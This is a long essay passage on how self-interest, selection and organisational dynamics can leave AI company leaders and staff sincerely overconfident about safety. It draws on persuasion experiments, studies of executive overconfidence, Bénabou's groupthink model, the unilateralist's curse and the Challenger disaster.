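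They came to think better of Mark themselves, and the participants whose viewing was most biased wrote the most persuasive messages. In Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, von Hippel said, "We convince ourselves, and we convince others," and noted that a single study had shown all the steps Trivers described.

However, the evidence that belief itself made people more persuasive is weaker than it looks, because Smith and colleagues chose what each person had to argue but not who came to believe it. Someone who kept watching until Mark did a good deed could write about it, which would make the message more persuasive even if the writer still privately disliked him.

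Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in people's views of themselves. Participants overestimated their own test performance more when they expected to persuade others that they had done well. When they could gather information about their performance, they searched in ways likely to produce flattering answers. The extra confidence then made them more persuasive. The shift in belief was small, at 0.11 standard deviations among 600 online workers, according to Schwardmann and colleagues' comparison of such studies.

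In both experiments, people persuaded others in writing, so nobody could hear a trembling voice or see them look away. Belief must have helped in some other way, perhaps through better material or more assured wording. The evidence that believers persuade because they don't show signs of lying therefore comes mostly from the Munich interviews.

A company that has already drafted its launch announcement could approach safety testing much as these writers approached watching Mark, running more tests if the early results are bad and stopping once it has something good to report.

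### Other reasons to be overconfident

People may overrate themselves because it feels good, or because it motivates them to try harder. Defenders of Trivers's view, as described in Scientific American, reply that feeling good doesn't by itself help anyone survive or reproduce, and that evolution could have made people more motivated without distorting their beliefs. This reply isn't very convincing, since evolution doesn't always find the neatest solution. A better reply is that both groups in Munich had the same reasons to want to feel clever and differed only in whether they expected the interviews, yet the people who expected them were more confident.

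The interviews also gave the contestants other reasons to believe in themselves. They might have enjoyed expecting to win €15, wanted to feel less guilty about exaggerating, or wanted to look consistent to the experimenter. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested for these three motives in their second experiment. They found no evidence for any of them, but they found suggestive evidence that people wanted to be persuasive.

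In *Protesting too much*, published alongside von Hippel and Trivers's paper, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec raised a related objection. They argued that the hypothesis ignores the moral discomfort of deceiving others and has trouble explaining the gap people often notice between what self-deceivers say and what they believe. They proposed that self-deception is partly self-signaling, in which people say or do things to give themselves evidence of what they are like. A founder who opens every staff meeting by repeating the company's mission may be trying to reassure himself, and may not fully believe it even then.

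The private estimates in Munich and at the debates are evidence against the view that self-deceivers never come to believe what they say. People stood to lose money if they reported something they didn't believe, and their answers still shifted. But the shifts were only a few points, so people may still have had a good deal of doubt.

It's also possible that self-persuasion is just a by-product of preparing to argue. The debaters came up with, on average, almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and may not have taken into account that they had been looking for such arguments. Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this accounts for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. They say their experiment can't show whether self-persuasion exists because it helps people persuade. This matters a lot for Trivers's evolutionary theory, but less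 for judging an AI leader, whose beliefs would shift either way.

These experiments also don't show that people still know the truth at some level, because the researchers measured only what people consciously believed. Von Hippel and Trivers think people often do know it, for instance through an accurate memory that isn't conscious. The conscious beliefs are enough for self-deception in Mele's weaker sense, which doesn't require also knowing the truth.

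A more practical doubt is whether the effects last. At the online tournaments, the researchers repeated their factual questions on the second day. About 80% of the gap measured just after the debates remained, although the debaters had taken part in at least one other debate since. But a day is very short compared with the life of a company, and the competitions ended too soon for a longer test.

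### Founders and their audiences

Founders differ from the laboratory volunteers, online workers and competitive debaters in these experiments. A founder has to keep persuading investors, recruits, customers and officials for years, always on behalf of the same company, whereas the debaters got a new motion each round and might have to oppose one they would personally have supported.

The evidence doesn't show that this repetition makes the effect larger, though it might. An hour of arguing didn't consistently widen the gap between the debaters, so we can't assume that every pitch shifts a founder's beliefs by another 7 points. Repetition may matter more because it stops the effect from wearing off, since most founders never get a long break from arguing for their company. During the debates, disagreements that came from people's own politics shrank, while those that came from their assigned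 side mostly persisted. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that a disagreement lasts when people have to keep arguing their side of it.

Many founders probably believed in their mission before they pitched it, so persuading others can explain at most how their beliefs changed afterwards. Investors also have much more time than the Munich employers had, and can hire experts to check a founder's claims.

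Customers can find out fairly quickly whether a model writes good code, but nobody can yet check whether a company will handle a far more powerful model safely. When a founder claims that the company will, people may rely more on how sure the founder seems. The leading AI companies largely fit the conditions under which Schwardmann and van der Weele expect overconfidence to be most common: ability is hard to measure, competition is fierce and success depends on persuasion.

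The evidence about inflated confidence is also relevant to founders. Unlike the belief that powerful AI will go well, a founder's belief that their own company should be the one to build it is largely a belief about themselves, and it resembles the Munich participants' belief that they were in the top two. If the heads of four companies each think theirs is the most careful, at least three are wrong.

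Some evidence comes from people who sell for a living. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research showing that financial advisers put their own money into the underperforming funds they earn commissions on. They also cite a study of the housing bubble that burst in 2007–8, in which sales staff at mortgage providers did worse with their own property investments than non-specialists. These people seem to have been sincere, since they invested their own money. Selling may have made them too optimistic, but optimists may also be more likely to go into sales.

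Schwardmann and colleagues speculate that founders who court investors can become overconfident in the same way, and mention Theranos, a blood-testing company that collapsed. A jury later convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors, so at least some of what she told them was insincere. But a founder can lie about what a product does today and still believe that it will eventually work.

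## Why leaders may hold such beliefs more strongly than others

Outsiders can sometimes infer what a founder believes from what she does with her own money. Economists have used such choices to study executives, bankers and managers. Their work helps answer the reasonable objection that most participants in the experiments described so far were students or volunteers with little to lose. An executive knows her industry and could lose a fortune by misjudging it, so one might expect her to be more careful.

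*CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment* (Malmendier and Tate, 2004) gives several reasons to expect chief executives to be more overconfident than other people. Chief executives who chose a project themselves tend to think they can control how it turns out. They also strongly want it to succeed, since their wealth and their next job depend on the company. And it's hard to measure how good they are at choosing projects, even afterwards, because so much else affects a company's results. All of these reasons apply to the heads of AI companies.

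### Executives who hold their options too long

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually for ten years. If the fixed price is $20 and the share rises to $50, an executive can buy the share, sell it and keep the $30 difference. A cautious executive would do this fairly early and put the money elsewhere, because his salary, his other shares and his reputation already depend on the same company. An executive who holds the option year after year presumably expects the price to keep rising under his leadership.

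Malmendier and Tate studied the chief executives of 477 large American companies between 1980 and 1994. By one measure, 85 of 661 executives (13%) were overconfident, because they had kept an option to buy company shares at a fixed price until its last year. The median share price was by then 253% above the fixed price, so an executive who could buy at $20 could have sold at about $70. Another measure covered only the 113 executives who had at least twice held a very profitable option five years after receiving it, and 58 of them (51%) had repeatedly failed to cash in. These rates differ too much to show how common overconfidence is among executives.

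If executives who held on to their stock options had good inside information, they should have done better than people who cashed in and bought a broad range of shares. On average they didn't, and the typical late holder beat the S&P 500 only 46% of the time. Forgetfulness doesn't explain the delay either, since more than 68% of those who kept an option to its last year had made other trades in their own holdings shortly before. They seem to have sincerely overrated their companies, and they backed that view with their own money.

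Such beliefs also affected what the companies did. In Malmendier and Tate's model, an executive should invest until one more dollar of investment brings back exactly one dollar. Suppose he overrates all returns by 25%. He will stop when he thinks the last dollar brings back a dollar, but it will really bring back

1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.80

or 80 cents. He can do this only while the company has cash or can borrow cheaply. If it would have to issue new shares, he holds back, because he thinks the market is undervaluing them. The model therefore predicts that overconfident executives' investment will depend more on how much cash their company has, and the data showed this pattern. These executives believed they were serving their shareholders, so paying them in shares would not necessarily have corrected them.

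Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, found the same investment pattern in a new sample. They also list innocent reasons for holding an option, such as delaying tax or obeying a board that forbids cashing in. To find out what late holders were like, they used a consulting firm's four-hour interviews with more than 2,600 candidates for management jobs. Of these, 67 later ran public companies, and nine of those held their options late. The nine had scored lower than the others on analytical skills, listening and openness to criticism, roughly as one would expect of overconfident people, but nine is a very small sample.

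AI founders who keep their shares may likewise believe in their companies, though they may also want to keep control. Keeping shares is also weak evidence of what a founder thinks about safety. She might expect her company to earn a great deal whatever she thinks of the risk of catastrophe. Even believing that AI might kill everyone would give her no financial reason to sell, because the money would be useless to her if it did.

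### Mortgage managers' own homes

Wall Street managers who expected the American housing crash of 2007–9 would presumably have protected their own homes, so what they did with those homes is evidence of whether they saw it coming. Many people concluded after the crash that Wall Street had, and lawsuits turned up emails in which people who created mortgage investments called them garbage.

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, checked this in public property records. They drew 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a 2006 conference on securitization, which is packaging loans into tradable investments. They compared them with 400 financial analysts who covered large companies outside homebuilding, and with 400 lawyers who didn't practice real estate law.

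The managers were no more likely than the others to sell homes before the crash, and they bought more. In 2005, close to the peak, they made about 12 purchases of a second home or a more expensive one per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 among the analysts and 8 among the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for who already owned several homes, only the gap with the analysts was statistically significant. The managers were particularly keen to buy in Southern California, where prices rose and fell much further than in New York.

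The managers' bonuses had also grown, which could explain some of the buying. But the analysts' incomes rose too, and the managers' purchases were not especially cautious relative to their incomes. Many of the managers who lost their jobs then had to sell, which suggests they had expected the boom to last.

Managers whose firms created and sold mortgage investments did worse when trading their own homes than managers whose firms bought those investments. Compared with keeping the homes they owned in 2000, the sellers lost about 6 percentage points more from their trades than the buyers did. If the sellers had knowingly sold bad investments, they should have been the first to get out of housing.

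Cheng and colleagues warn that the managers weren't subprime borrowers (people with poor credit records), so their own homes show little about what they thought of subprime loans. A manager could have known that the loans he was packaging were bad and still believed that house prices in general would hold up, so the emails and the house purchases are compatible. The researchers also couldn't see whether managers had bet against housing in some other way, though this was difficult and expensive.

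The study also doesn't show that the managers were biased, because nobody may have been able to recognize the bubble from the information available. In an early draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that real estate lawyers, who also knew the market, did better than the managers. That would suggest that the managers' stake was the problem, but the comparison deserves little weight because the published article doesn't include it.

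### Managers who see their ranking every quarter

The managers had no clear warning from house prices until it was too late. *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) studied about 230 store managers at a food and beverage chain who received frequent, accurate feedback, which might be expected to cure overconfidence. Every quarter the company ranked them on profits, sales growth, customer service and a senior manager's review, and sent each of them a table with everyone's rank. The ranking determined a bonus, which at the median was about 22% of base salary.

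The researchers asked the managers to predict how they would do in a coming quarter and to recall their results from an earlier one, which they had received about two months before. Compared with a statistical forecast based on their past rankings, 48% were overconfident and 21% underconfident. Managers with long experience were overconfident too, although they had seen many more results.

The best-performing managers remembered their results quite accurately. The others often misremembered theirs, usually as better than they were. Ordinary forgetting could explain some of this, because a manager who came last can only misremember upwards. But it should also have led the best performers to remember doing worse than they did, and they were mostly right. The managers with the most flattering memories were also particularly likely to make overconfident predictions.

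These managers were probably sincere, since they would have gained little by lying about a rank that every other manager could look up. The results also fit Zimmermann's laboratory finding that bad feedback fades from memory within a month, but the managers' feedback was about their real jobs and affected their pay. Huffman and colleagues don't rule out other causes, such as managers underestimating how much they can learn about their ability from any one result.

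Such beliefs don't always do damage. The overconfident managers performed no worse than the others, though they tended to hire fewer assistant managers and, in an experiment on delegation, gave employees less discretion.

If store managers can misremember a number in a table, an AI leader could more easily misremember how serious an ambiguous warning was.

### Politicians and the effects of power

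Elected politicians also make decisions for a living. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments that tested whether 954 Danish politicians could correctly interpret information that contradicted their attitudes. The politicians' attitudes affected how they read the information in all three areas tested: schools, rehabilitation after surgery and road maintenance.

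Anna, in the earlier example, reasonably doubted a safety test because she already thought the model was safe, but that reasoning doesn't excuse the politicians' mistakes. She had to judge whether the test was sound, while they had to interpret information whose correct meaning didn't depend on their view of the policy. Still, they may have misread it because of what they expected to see, not what they wanted to see. They also had political views at stake rather than money.

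Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports that results were largely the same for ordinary voters as for politicians. Holding office didn't seem to protect politicians from this bias or make them much more biased than other people.

There is reason to be cautious about the popular idea that power itself distorts judgement. In many experiments on power, psychologists ask students to remember a time when they had power over someone, or put one student in charge of another for an hour. It's hard to know what these experiments show about someone who has run a large company for ten years.

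Evidence from real companies is more relevant but harder to interpret. Malmendier and Tate found that investment depended more on available cash when the chief executive was also president or chairman of the board. Power may have made these executives more sure of themselves. Or they may have been just as sure before, but with more power, fewer people could stop them. It may also be that boards gave extra titles to executives who were already very confident.

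### The most optimistic actor decides

Leaders could hold stronger beliefs than other people because those beliefs made them more likely to become leaders, even if power, money or anything else never changed their minds. Yudkowsky and Soares made this argument about OpenAI, pointing out that the people most worried about superintelligence didn't found the company. The selection can continue after a company exists. The employers in the Munich interviews gave higher ratings to more confident contestants, and if investors and boards do the same, confident people will get more money and better jobs. Guenzel and Malmendier, in *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, argue that biases matter at every stage of a chief executive's career, starting with the appointment.

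*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a clear case of selection. Suppose that several people can each go ahead with a project that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for the world, but they estimate the project's value with some error. If each acts on their own estimate, the project goes ahead as soon as one person thinks it is good, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic person's estimate.

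Suppose a project's true value is −1, so the world would be better off without it. Each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An actor wrongly approves the project if their error is greater than +1, which happens about 16% of the time, so a single actor correctly refuses about 84% of the time.

Now suppose there are ten actors with independent errors. The project stays on the shelf only if all ten refuse, so the probability that at least one goes ahead is

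1 − 0.841¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

or 82%. With four actors it is already about 50%. The average of the ten estimates would usually be close to the truth, but the highest of them would average about +0.5. An outsider who met only the person who went ahead would find someone who sincerely believed in a harmful project, and might wrongly suspect a motive.

Self-interest can make this worse. Suppose it raises everyone's estimate by 0.3 standard deviations, about the size of the shift in the Munich experiments. A single actor now wrongly approves 24% of the time instead of 16%, and at least one of ten does so 94% of the time instead of 82%. In this example, going from one actor to ten raises the chance of a wrong approval far more than the bias does.

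The calculation assumes that the actors make independent errors. AI leaders read the same research, hire from the same places and often know each other, so their errors are probably related. If all ten actors made the same error, the chance that at least one would go ahead would be 16%, the same as for a single actor. If their errors were only partly related, the chance would be between 16% and 82%. The model also assumes that the project has the same value whoever undertakes it, but AI companies often argue that it matters a great deal who builds the technology.

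Polling the companies wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Bostrom and colleagues suggest a majority vote as one remedy, but note that a vote among those able to act may be skewed because it leaves out people who thought the project was a bad idea and so never prepared for it. For the same reason, agreement among the heads of frontier AI companies is weak evidence that they are right.

An actor who understands the problem can correct for it alone, by asking what the project is worth if everyone else has judged it to be bad. In one version of their model, Bostrom and colleagues assume that projects are as likely to be good as bad, and that their true values vary as much as the errors in the actors' estimates. If four actors could go ahead, each should do so only if their own estimate is above +1, instead of above 0. A leader could accept this reasoning and still sincerely believe that the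 project is good.

The same reasoning applies to people who can block a project. If any one of ten regulators can veto a useful technology, the most pessimistic of them decides, and the technology may never arrive. So the model shows only that a harmful project is more likely to go ahead when many people have the power to act alone, not that AI development is going too fast.

Critics also point to history. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede it is unclear whether more conformity would have made the past better. For example, most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong, yet Daniel Ellsberg's decision to do so in 1971 now looks right to many people. Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent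 action too much. The reply is fair but makes the argument hard to test. Past successes are also less reassuring about projects that can't be undone, because a society might not survive a mistake to learn from it.

### Telling selection from a change of mind

A survey that finds AI executives less worried than other experts can't show why they are less worried. To find out, researchers would need to know what people believed before they had a stake in AI, and then follow the same people over time.

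Suppose researchers ask 100 AI scientists how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe, and 20 of them later join or found frontier AI companies. If those 20 said 5% on average before joining, the others said 20%, and nobody's answer changes much afterwards, the difference comes from selection. If both groups began at 20% and only those 20 fell to 5% after joining, something about joining changed their minds.

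The researchers would have to track people who leave. If the most worried employees resigned, average worry inside the companies would fall even though nobody had changed their mind.

Even if people really do become less worried about AI after joining an AI company, self-interest need not be the reason, because they may have learned reassuring facts that outsiders don't know. Researchers could check whether these people become more worried again after they leave and sell their shares, since they would still know those facts. Researchers could also compare them with outside experts who have seen the same evidence but have no stake in the company.

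None of the studies of executives and managers described here does all of this. The consulting firm that supplied the interviews to Kaplan and colleagues typically assessed people before they became chief executives, so the late holders' weaknesses mostly seem to predate the job, which points towards selection. The store managers' false memories point away from selection, since they formed after the managers had seen the true result. The company may have hired people prone to such errors, but selection alone can't explain why they misremembered their ranks. The mortgage managers' purchases fit both explanations.

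The commission and Munich experiments, which assigned stakes at random, show that a stake can change what people believe, but the Munich effect was only a few percentage points. Differences between AI leaders and their critics are often much larger, so selection probably explains a good part of them. Some founders wrote about the dangers of AI before they had a company to defend, which allows a partial comparison with their current views. If a founder was just as optimistic then as now, taking away her shares would probably not change her mind.

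## How a whole organisation comes to share a convenient belief

A founder's optimism would do less damage if her staff corrected it. They see many of the same test results, and some of them know the technology better than she does. But their jobs, shares and reputations depend on the company, so they may come to share her belief or stop saying that they disagree.

### Why denial can spread between colleagues

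In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou built a mathematical model of how a group can end up ignoring bad news even though each member acts in their own interest.

In the model, people work on a joint project and all see the same news about its prospects. If the news is bad, each person can accept it or put it out of mind, for instance by explaining it away. Each then decides whether to keep putting effort into the project. Later they all find out how the project went. Each person's result depends on both their own decision and everyone else's.

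People in the model also enjoy looking forward to success and dread failure, so a loss starts to hurt as soon as they see it coming. Bénabou points out that many people avoid medical tests for fear of the result, even when testing is anonymous and everyone has health insurance. Denial spares people this dread, but they then keep working on a project they should have dropped.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why colleagues' behaviour matters. Suppose a manager receives a warning about a product. If she faces it, she can change her own plans and save 3. But she will also dread the loss that the company's troubles will cause her, and the dread is half as bad for her as the loss itself.

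If her colleagues heed the warning, she will lose only 2. Her dread is then 1, less than the 3 she can save, so she faces the warning. If they ignore it, she will lose 8. Her dread is then 4, more than the 3 she can save, so she looks away.

| | She faces the warning | She looks away |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues heed it | 3 − 2 − 1 = 0 | −2 |
| Colleagues ignore it | 3 − 8 − 4 = −9 | −8 |

If her colleagues are all in the same position, a group that faces the warning will keep facing it, and a group that ignores it will keep ignoring it. Everyone would be better off in the group that faces the warning, where each person ends up with 0 instead of −8. But a manager who faces it while everyone else ignores it ends up with −9 instead of −8. If her loss rises evenly with the share of colleagues who ignore the warning, she will start to ignore it too once more than two-thirds of them do.

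Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion". In his model, a group can get stuck in either pattern if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

Here q is the probability that the news is good. The project is worth θH if the news is good and θL if it's bad, and θL is negative if carrying on does harm. A share 1 − α of each person's result depends on colleagues.

The right side is the harm a person suffers when colleagues carry on after bad news. Someone in denial doesn't have to think about this harm, so denial becomes more tempting as the harm grows. The left side makes denial less tempting. People who often explain away bad news know they do it, so they can't fully trust the good news they remember, and it comforts them less. When the right side is larger, there is a range of sensitivity to dread in which the whole group may either face the facts or deny them.

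For example, suppose q is 0.8, θH is 5 and θL is −5. The left side is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the right side is 5 times the share that depends on colleagues, so the condition holds if that share is above 40%. If carrying on after bad news did much less harm, with θL at −1, the left side would be 1.2 and the right side could never exceed 1, so the group couldn't get stuck this way.

If colleagues' optimism helps people instead of harming them, denial by some makes others less likely to deny the truth. A player whose teammates refuse to believe they are losing can count on them to keep trying, so she finds it easier to face the true score.

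According to the model, denial is most likely to spread in ventures with new and complex technology, a profitable upside and a small chance of disaster, especially if people can't easily leave. Frontier AI companies fit this description rather well. Employees can resign, but if advanced AI caused a global catastrophe, they would suffer from it wherever they worked.

Denial can also spread downwards. A worker may lose her job if her manager ignores a warning, while the manager loses little if the worker is too optimistic. The manager's denial therefore makes the truth much more frightening for the worker than the worker's denial makes it for the manager. In the model, subordinates tend to follow their leader into realism or denial. In another version of the model, people choose whether to learn the bad news, and wilful ignorance can spread for similar reasons.

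### How good is the evidence?

Bénabou noted that nobody had formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm, so he relied on case studies. At Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock. They could have moved their money at almost any time, but most never did.

This is evidence against the idea that they privately saw the danger and kept quiet for fear of their bosses, since they could have protected their pensions without saying anything. But it doesn't show that their colleagues' denial made the truth harder to face, because many people never get round to changing their pension investments.

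Laboratory experiments have tested whether people's flattering beliefs grow stronger when they share them. Oprea and Yuksel paired people who had done about equally well on a test and let them watch each other's beliefs change. This strongly amplified their initial bias, apparently because they treated the other person's belief as more accurate when they liked it. Objective public signals didn't have this effect.

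Grunewald et al. found nearly the opposite in an online experiment. Communication reduced motivated beliefs, even among people with the same bias. But when people had first seen a range of outside opinions, communication strengthened those beliefs. Staff at AI companies hear many outside opinions about AI, so communication may strengthen their motivated beliefs too, though one online experiment is limited evidence.

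Neither experiment tested whether people avoid bad news because their colleagues' denial makes the future worse. Bénabou's model plausibly explains how denial could spread, but we don't know how often it spreads that way.

### Losing doubts without changing minds

An organisation can also end up with a convenient belief without anyone deceiving themselves, most simply by hiring people who already hold it. Bénabou describes an earlier economic model in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who agree with them, so people argue less about what to do and the firm is easier to run. A company could therefore have good reasons to hire believers and still end up without the people most likely to notice that it was wrong.

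Promotion can have a similar effect. If a boss thinks that people who share her view have better judgement, she will promote them faster, and they will choose the next people to promote. Doubters may then leave because nobody listens to them. Each departure makes the remaining doubters look more unusual.

Reports can also change on the way up. In another model that Bénabou mentions, a manager judges employees by her own impression of their work, so they slant their reports towards what they expect her to think, without coming to believe what they write. Suppose an engineer puts a risk at 8% and each of three managers halves it before passing it on, perhaps thinking that the person below worries too much. The chief executive will read that the risk is 1% and may sincerely believe it, although each manager made only a modest adjustment.

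Some people who discuss AI safety online go further and argue that an irresponsible company could consist entirely of responsible employees. They reason that a company that cared only about money would lose everything whether it went bankrupt or the world ended, so it would prefer a 1% chance of destroying the world to a 2% chance of bankruptcy. Its employees would presumably prefer the risk of bankruptcy.

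But the company could still take the gamble. It might have hired people who worry less or don't like to speak up, and only a small team might know how serious the risk was. An employee who knew and refused to help would probably lose their job to someone more willing. Refusing would work only if many people did it together, which is hard to organise. Ordinary hiring, secrecy and staff turnover could be enough to cause all this without anyone planning it.

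An OpenAI employee replied that most people in any company don't have strong beliefs about where their work is leading, and care more about their pay, colleagues and families. The employee added that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year, which made it very hard to keep a common culture. On this view, many employees neither share their leaders' convenient belief nor hold a rival belief that would make them object.

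The same employee said that many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that most of those who leave quit because they feel sidelined or unhappy rather than being fired. Another participant thought this supported the original argument, because if worried people keep staying away or leaving, the company is filtering them out, whether or not anyone intends it.

Other people questioned whether responsible employees would oppose the gamble at all. Those employees might think that if their company went bankrupt, a more reckless one would take its place.

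The argument is also hard to disprove. If a company has no policy of hiring unworried people, a critic can say that it favours them indirectly, by looking for "culture fit". If the records don't show that either, the critic can suggest something subtler. A proper test would have to track the people who leave and also compare the views of the people a company hired with those of similarly qualified people it turned down.

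### The space shuttle Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised against launching below 53°F. They feared that cold would affect the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the booster joints. Under pressure from NASA, Thiokol's managers overruled them. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F.

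The physicist Richard Feynman reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger disaster, that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The higher figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

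A safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought the failure rate for mature rockets might be lower, perhaps 1 in 50, and that very careful work might get it below 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that those rockets had no crew. They said the probability of success for a shuttle with people on board was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

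The engineers' estimates differed from one another as well as from management's. NASA management put the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 100,000, engineers at the manufacturer put it at 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put it at 1 in 300. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA put it at 1 or 2 in 100. He perhaps had the least at stake, and he gave the highest estimate. This is what one would expect if interests affected the estimates, but four estimates can't establish a pattern.

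Feynman also showed how people had argued themselves into accepting more risk. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring through a third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage went three times as deep, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under a normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because its beams were not meant to crack at all.

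Officials also took comfort from the flights that had come home safely. There had been 24 of these before Challenger's last launch. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was

0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

or 79%. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was almost 100%. The safe flights were thus only about 1.3 times as likely on the managers' estimate as on the engineers', which is very weak evidence for a difference of a thousandfold. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

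Feynman offered two explanations for the managers' figure. They might have wanted to assure the government that the shuttle was safe so that funding would continue. Or they might have sincerely believed the figure, which would mean they communicated astonishingly badly with their own engineers. He didn't choose between these explanations, but he wrote that officials "fooled themselves" about the O-rings.

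The NASA group that checked the shuttle's flight software behaved differently. It tested the software as a suspicious customer would, and took every error very seriously. Feynman found no sign there of the gradual decline in standards that he saw with the boosters and engines.

### An explanation that doesn't need a motive

In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded from NASA's records that the managers had followed the rules and that the launch was a mistake, not misconduct. She had expected to find what she calls "amoral calculators", managers who knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule.

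In her account, the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters came to accept the damage together, over several years. They expected some problems because the design was new, and most flights came back without booster damage. When damage occurred, they looked for the cause, found something that seemed specific to that flight, fixed it and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. Each decision seemed reasonable at the time, but together they let the boosters depart further and further from the designers' intentions. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance".

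People higher up couldn't easily see the pattern. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and senior managers relied on summaries from the groups responsible for them. NASA's reviewers were supposed to find flaws in the groups' analyses, but they could only challenge what the groups presented. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy" because it came from how the organisation divided its work, not from anyone hiding things.

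The same problems affected the telephone meeting on the night before the launch, in which thirty-four people in three places discussed the cold. Thiokol's staff left the line to talk privately, and when they came back, their managers recommended launching. The people at the other sites didn't know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers didn't know that people elsewhere had expected the launch to be called off.

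The engineers had also failed to make their best case. After the disaster, two investigators who weren't engineers plotted temperature against booster damage for all the earlier launches and found a clear link. The engineers had the data to do this before the launch, but nobody thought of it.

Vaughan says that engineers and managers shared a belief that the boosters were acceptable, while Feynman reports that their estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle differed by a factor of a thousand. Both could be true, because an engineer could put that risk at 1 in 100 and still think the booster seal was safe enough to fly.

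Vaughan's account shows that a group can accept growing danger without any individual wanting to believe the situation is safe, but it doesn't rule out motivated reasoning. She says pressure to keep to the schedule influenced engineers and managers before they consciously weighed anything, which is close to how Kunda thinks wishes work. NASA's managers were also unusually harsh in challenging the advice not to launch, partly because the schedule mattered so much. Unlike the mortgage managers who bought houses, they made no private bets that would show what they believed.

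The two explanations predict different behaviour from managers with nothing to gain from a launch. If Vaughan is right, they would have made much the same mistake if they had worked with the same summaries and procedures. If motive was the main cause, they would have been more likely to stop it. An AI company could make the kind of mistake Vaughan describes by investigating each instance of bad behaviour in its models separately, finding a local cause every time and never plotting all the instances on one chart.

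### Slanted accounts from inside a company

Drake Thomas has discussed how such errors might arise at Anthropic. According to his online profile, as of October 2024 he was working on the company's pretraining team, which handles the first main stage of training a model. He was responding to the suggestion that Anthropic's leaders might be using their persuasiveness and inside knowledge to convince staff that everything they did served the company's mission.

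Thomas found it extremely implausible that the leaders were jointly deceiving staff to maximise profit. One reason was that the company has many employees of the kind who had left OpenAI in protest at such behaviour, and it would be hard to keep a conspiracy going among them. He thought people should watch instead for well-meaning leaders who hold biased beliefs about what would be best for the mission, or who report things selectively in ways that "don't feel internally like deception". He added that some of a company's bad decisions come from incompetence, or from busy people forgetting to do things.

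Thomas works at Anthropic, so he has a stake in thinking well of its leaders, but he has also seen more of the company than most of its critics have. He thought problems of this kind must exist to some degree, and that the important question was how large they were.

Harsher critics think self-serving beliefs have a very large effect. They expect people at a frontier AI company to adjust their account of the company to justify whatever it does to gain power. In their view, the company will fund safety research and keep its promises while this requires little sacrifice, but when safety and power seriously conflict, it will choose power. Its staff will find reasons why this was the responsible choice, and those who can't accept the reasons will leave. These critics allow that everyone involved may be sincere, including the chief executive.

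This view could explain a lot, but it is hard to disprove, because when a company does something for safety, a critic can always say that it was cheap or good publicity. There are also apparent exceptions, such as the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in 2023, although he returned within days. One of the harsher critics admitted being somewhat less sure of the view after Anthropic resisted the US Defense Department over limits on the military use of its models.

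Thomas and the harsher critics agree that a company can mislead itself even if no one in charge is lying. They disagree about what happens when caution would mean losing money or a lead over competitors, so safety measures that sacrifice little of either can't show who is right. Better evidence would come from cases in which caution would clearly mean such a loss, including those in which the company went ahead anyway.

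## The arguments AI leaders give for building, and how to test them

Several heads of AI companies say that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and that this is a reason for them to build it. Others think people exaggerate the danger, though few claim that their work is harmless. Either way, their arguments favour what they are already doing. C. S. Lewis's advice to check the arguments before asking about the motives makes sense here.

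### "Somebody will build it anyway"

In May 2015, about half a year before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If so, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, might start a "Manhattan Project for AI".

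If AI will arrive whatever Altman does, nobody can blame him for it, and he may as well do the interesting work of building it. Believing this argument therefore eases a builder's conscience and also helps the business.

The argument that someone else would build AI anyway is largely true of any single company. By 2015, Google owned DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory. Researchers take their ideas with them when they change employers, and if one company closed, its rivals would hire its staff and serve its customers.

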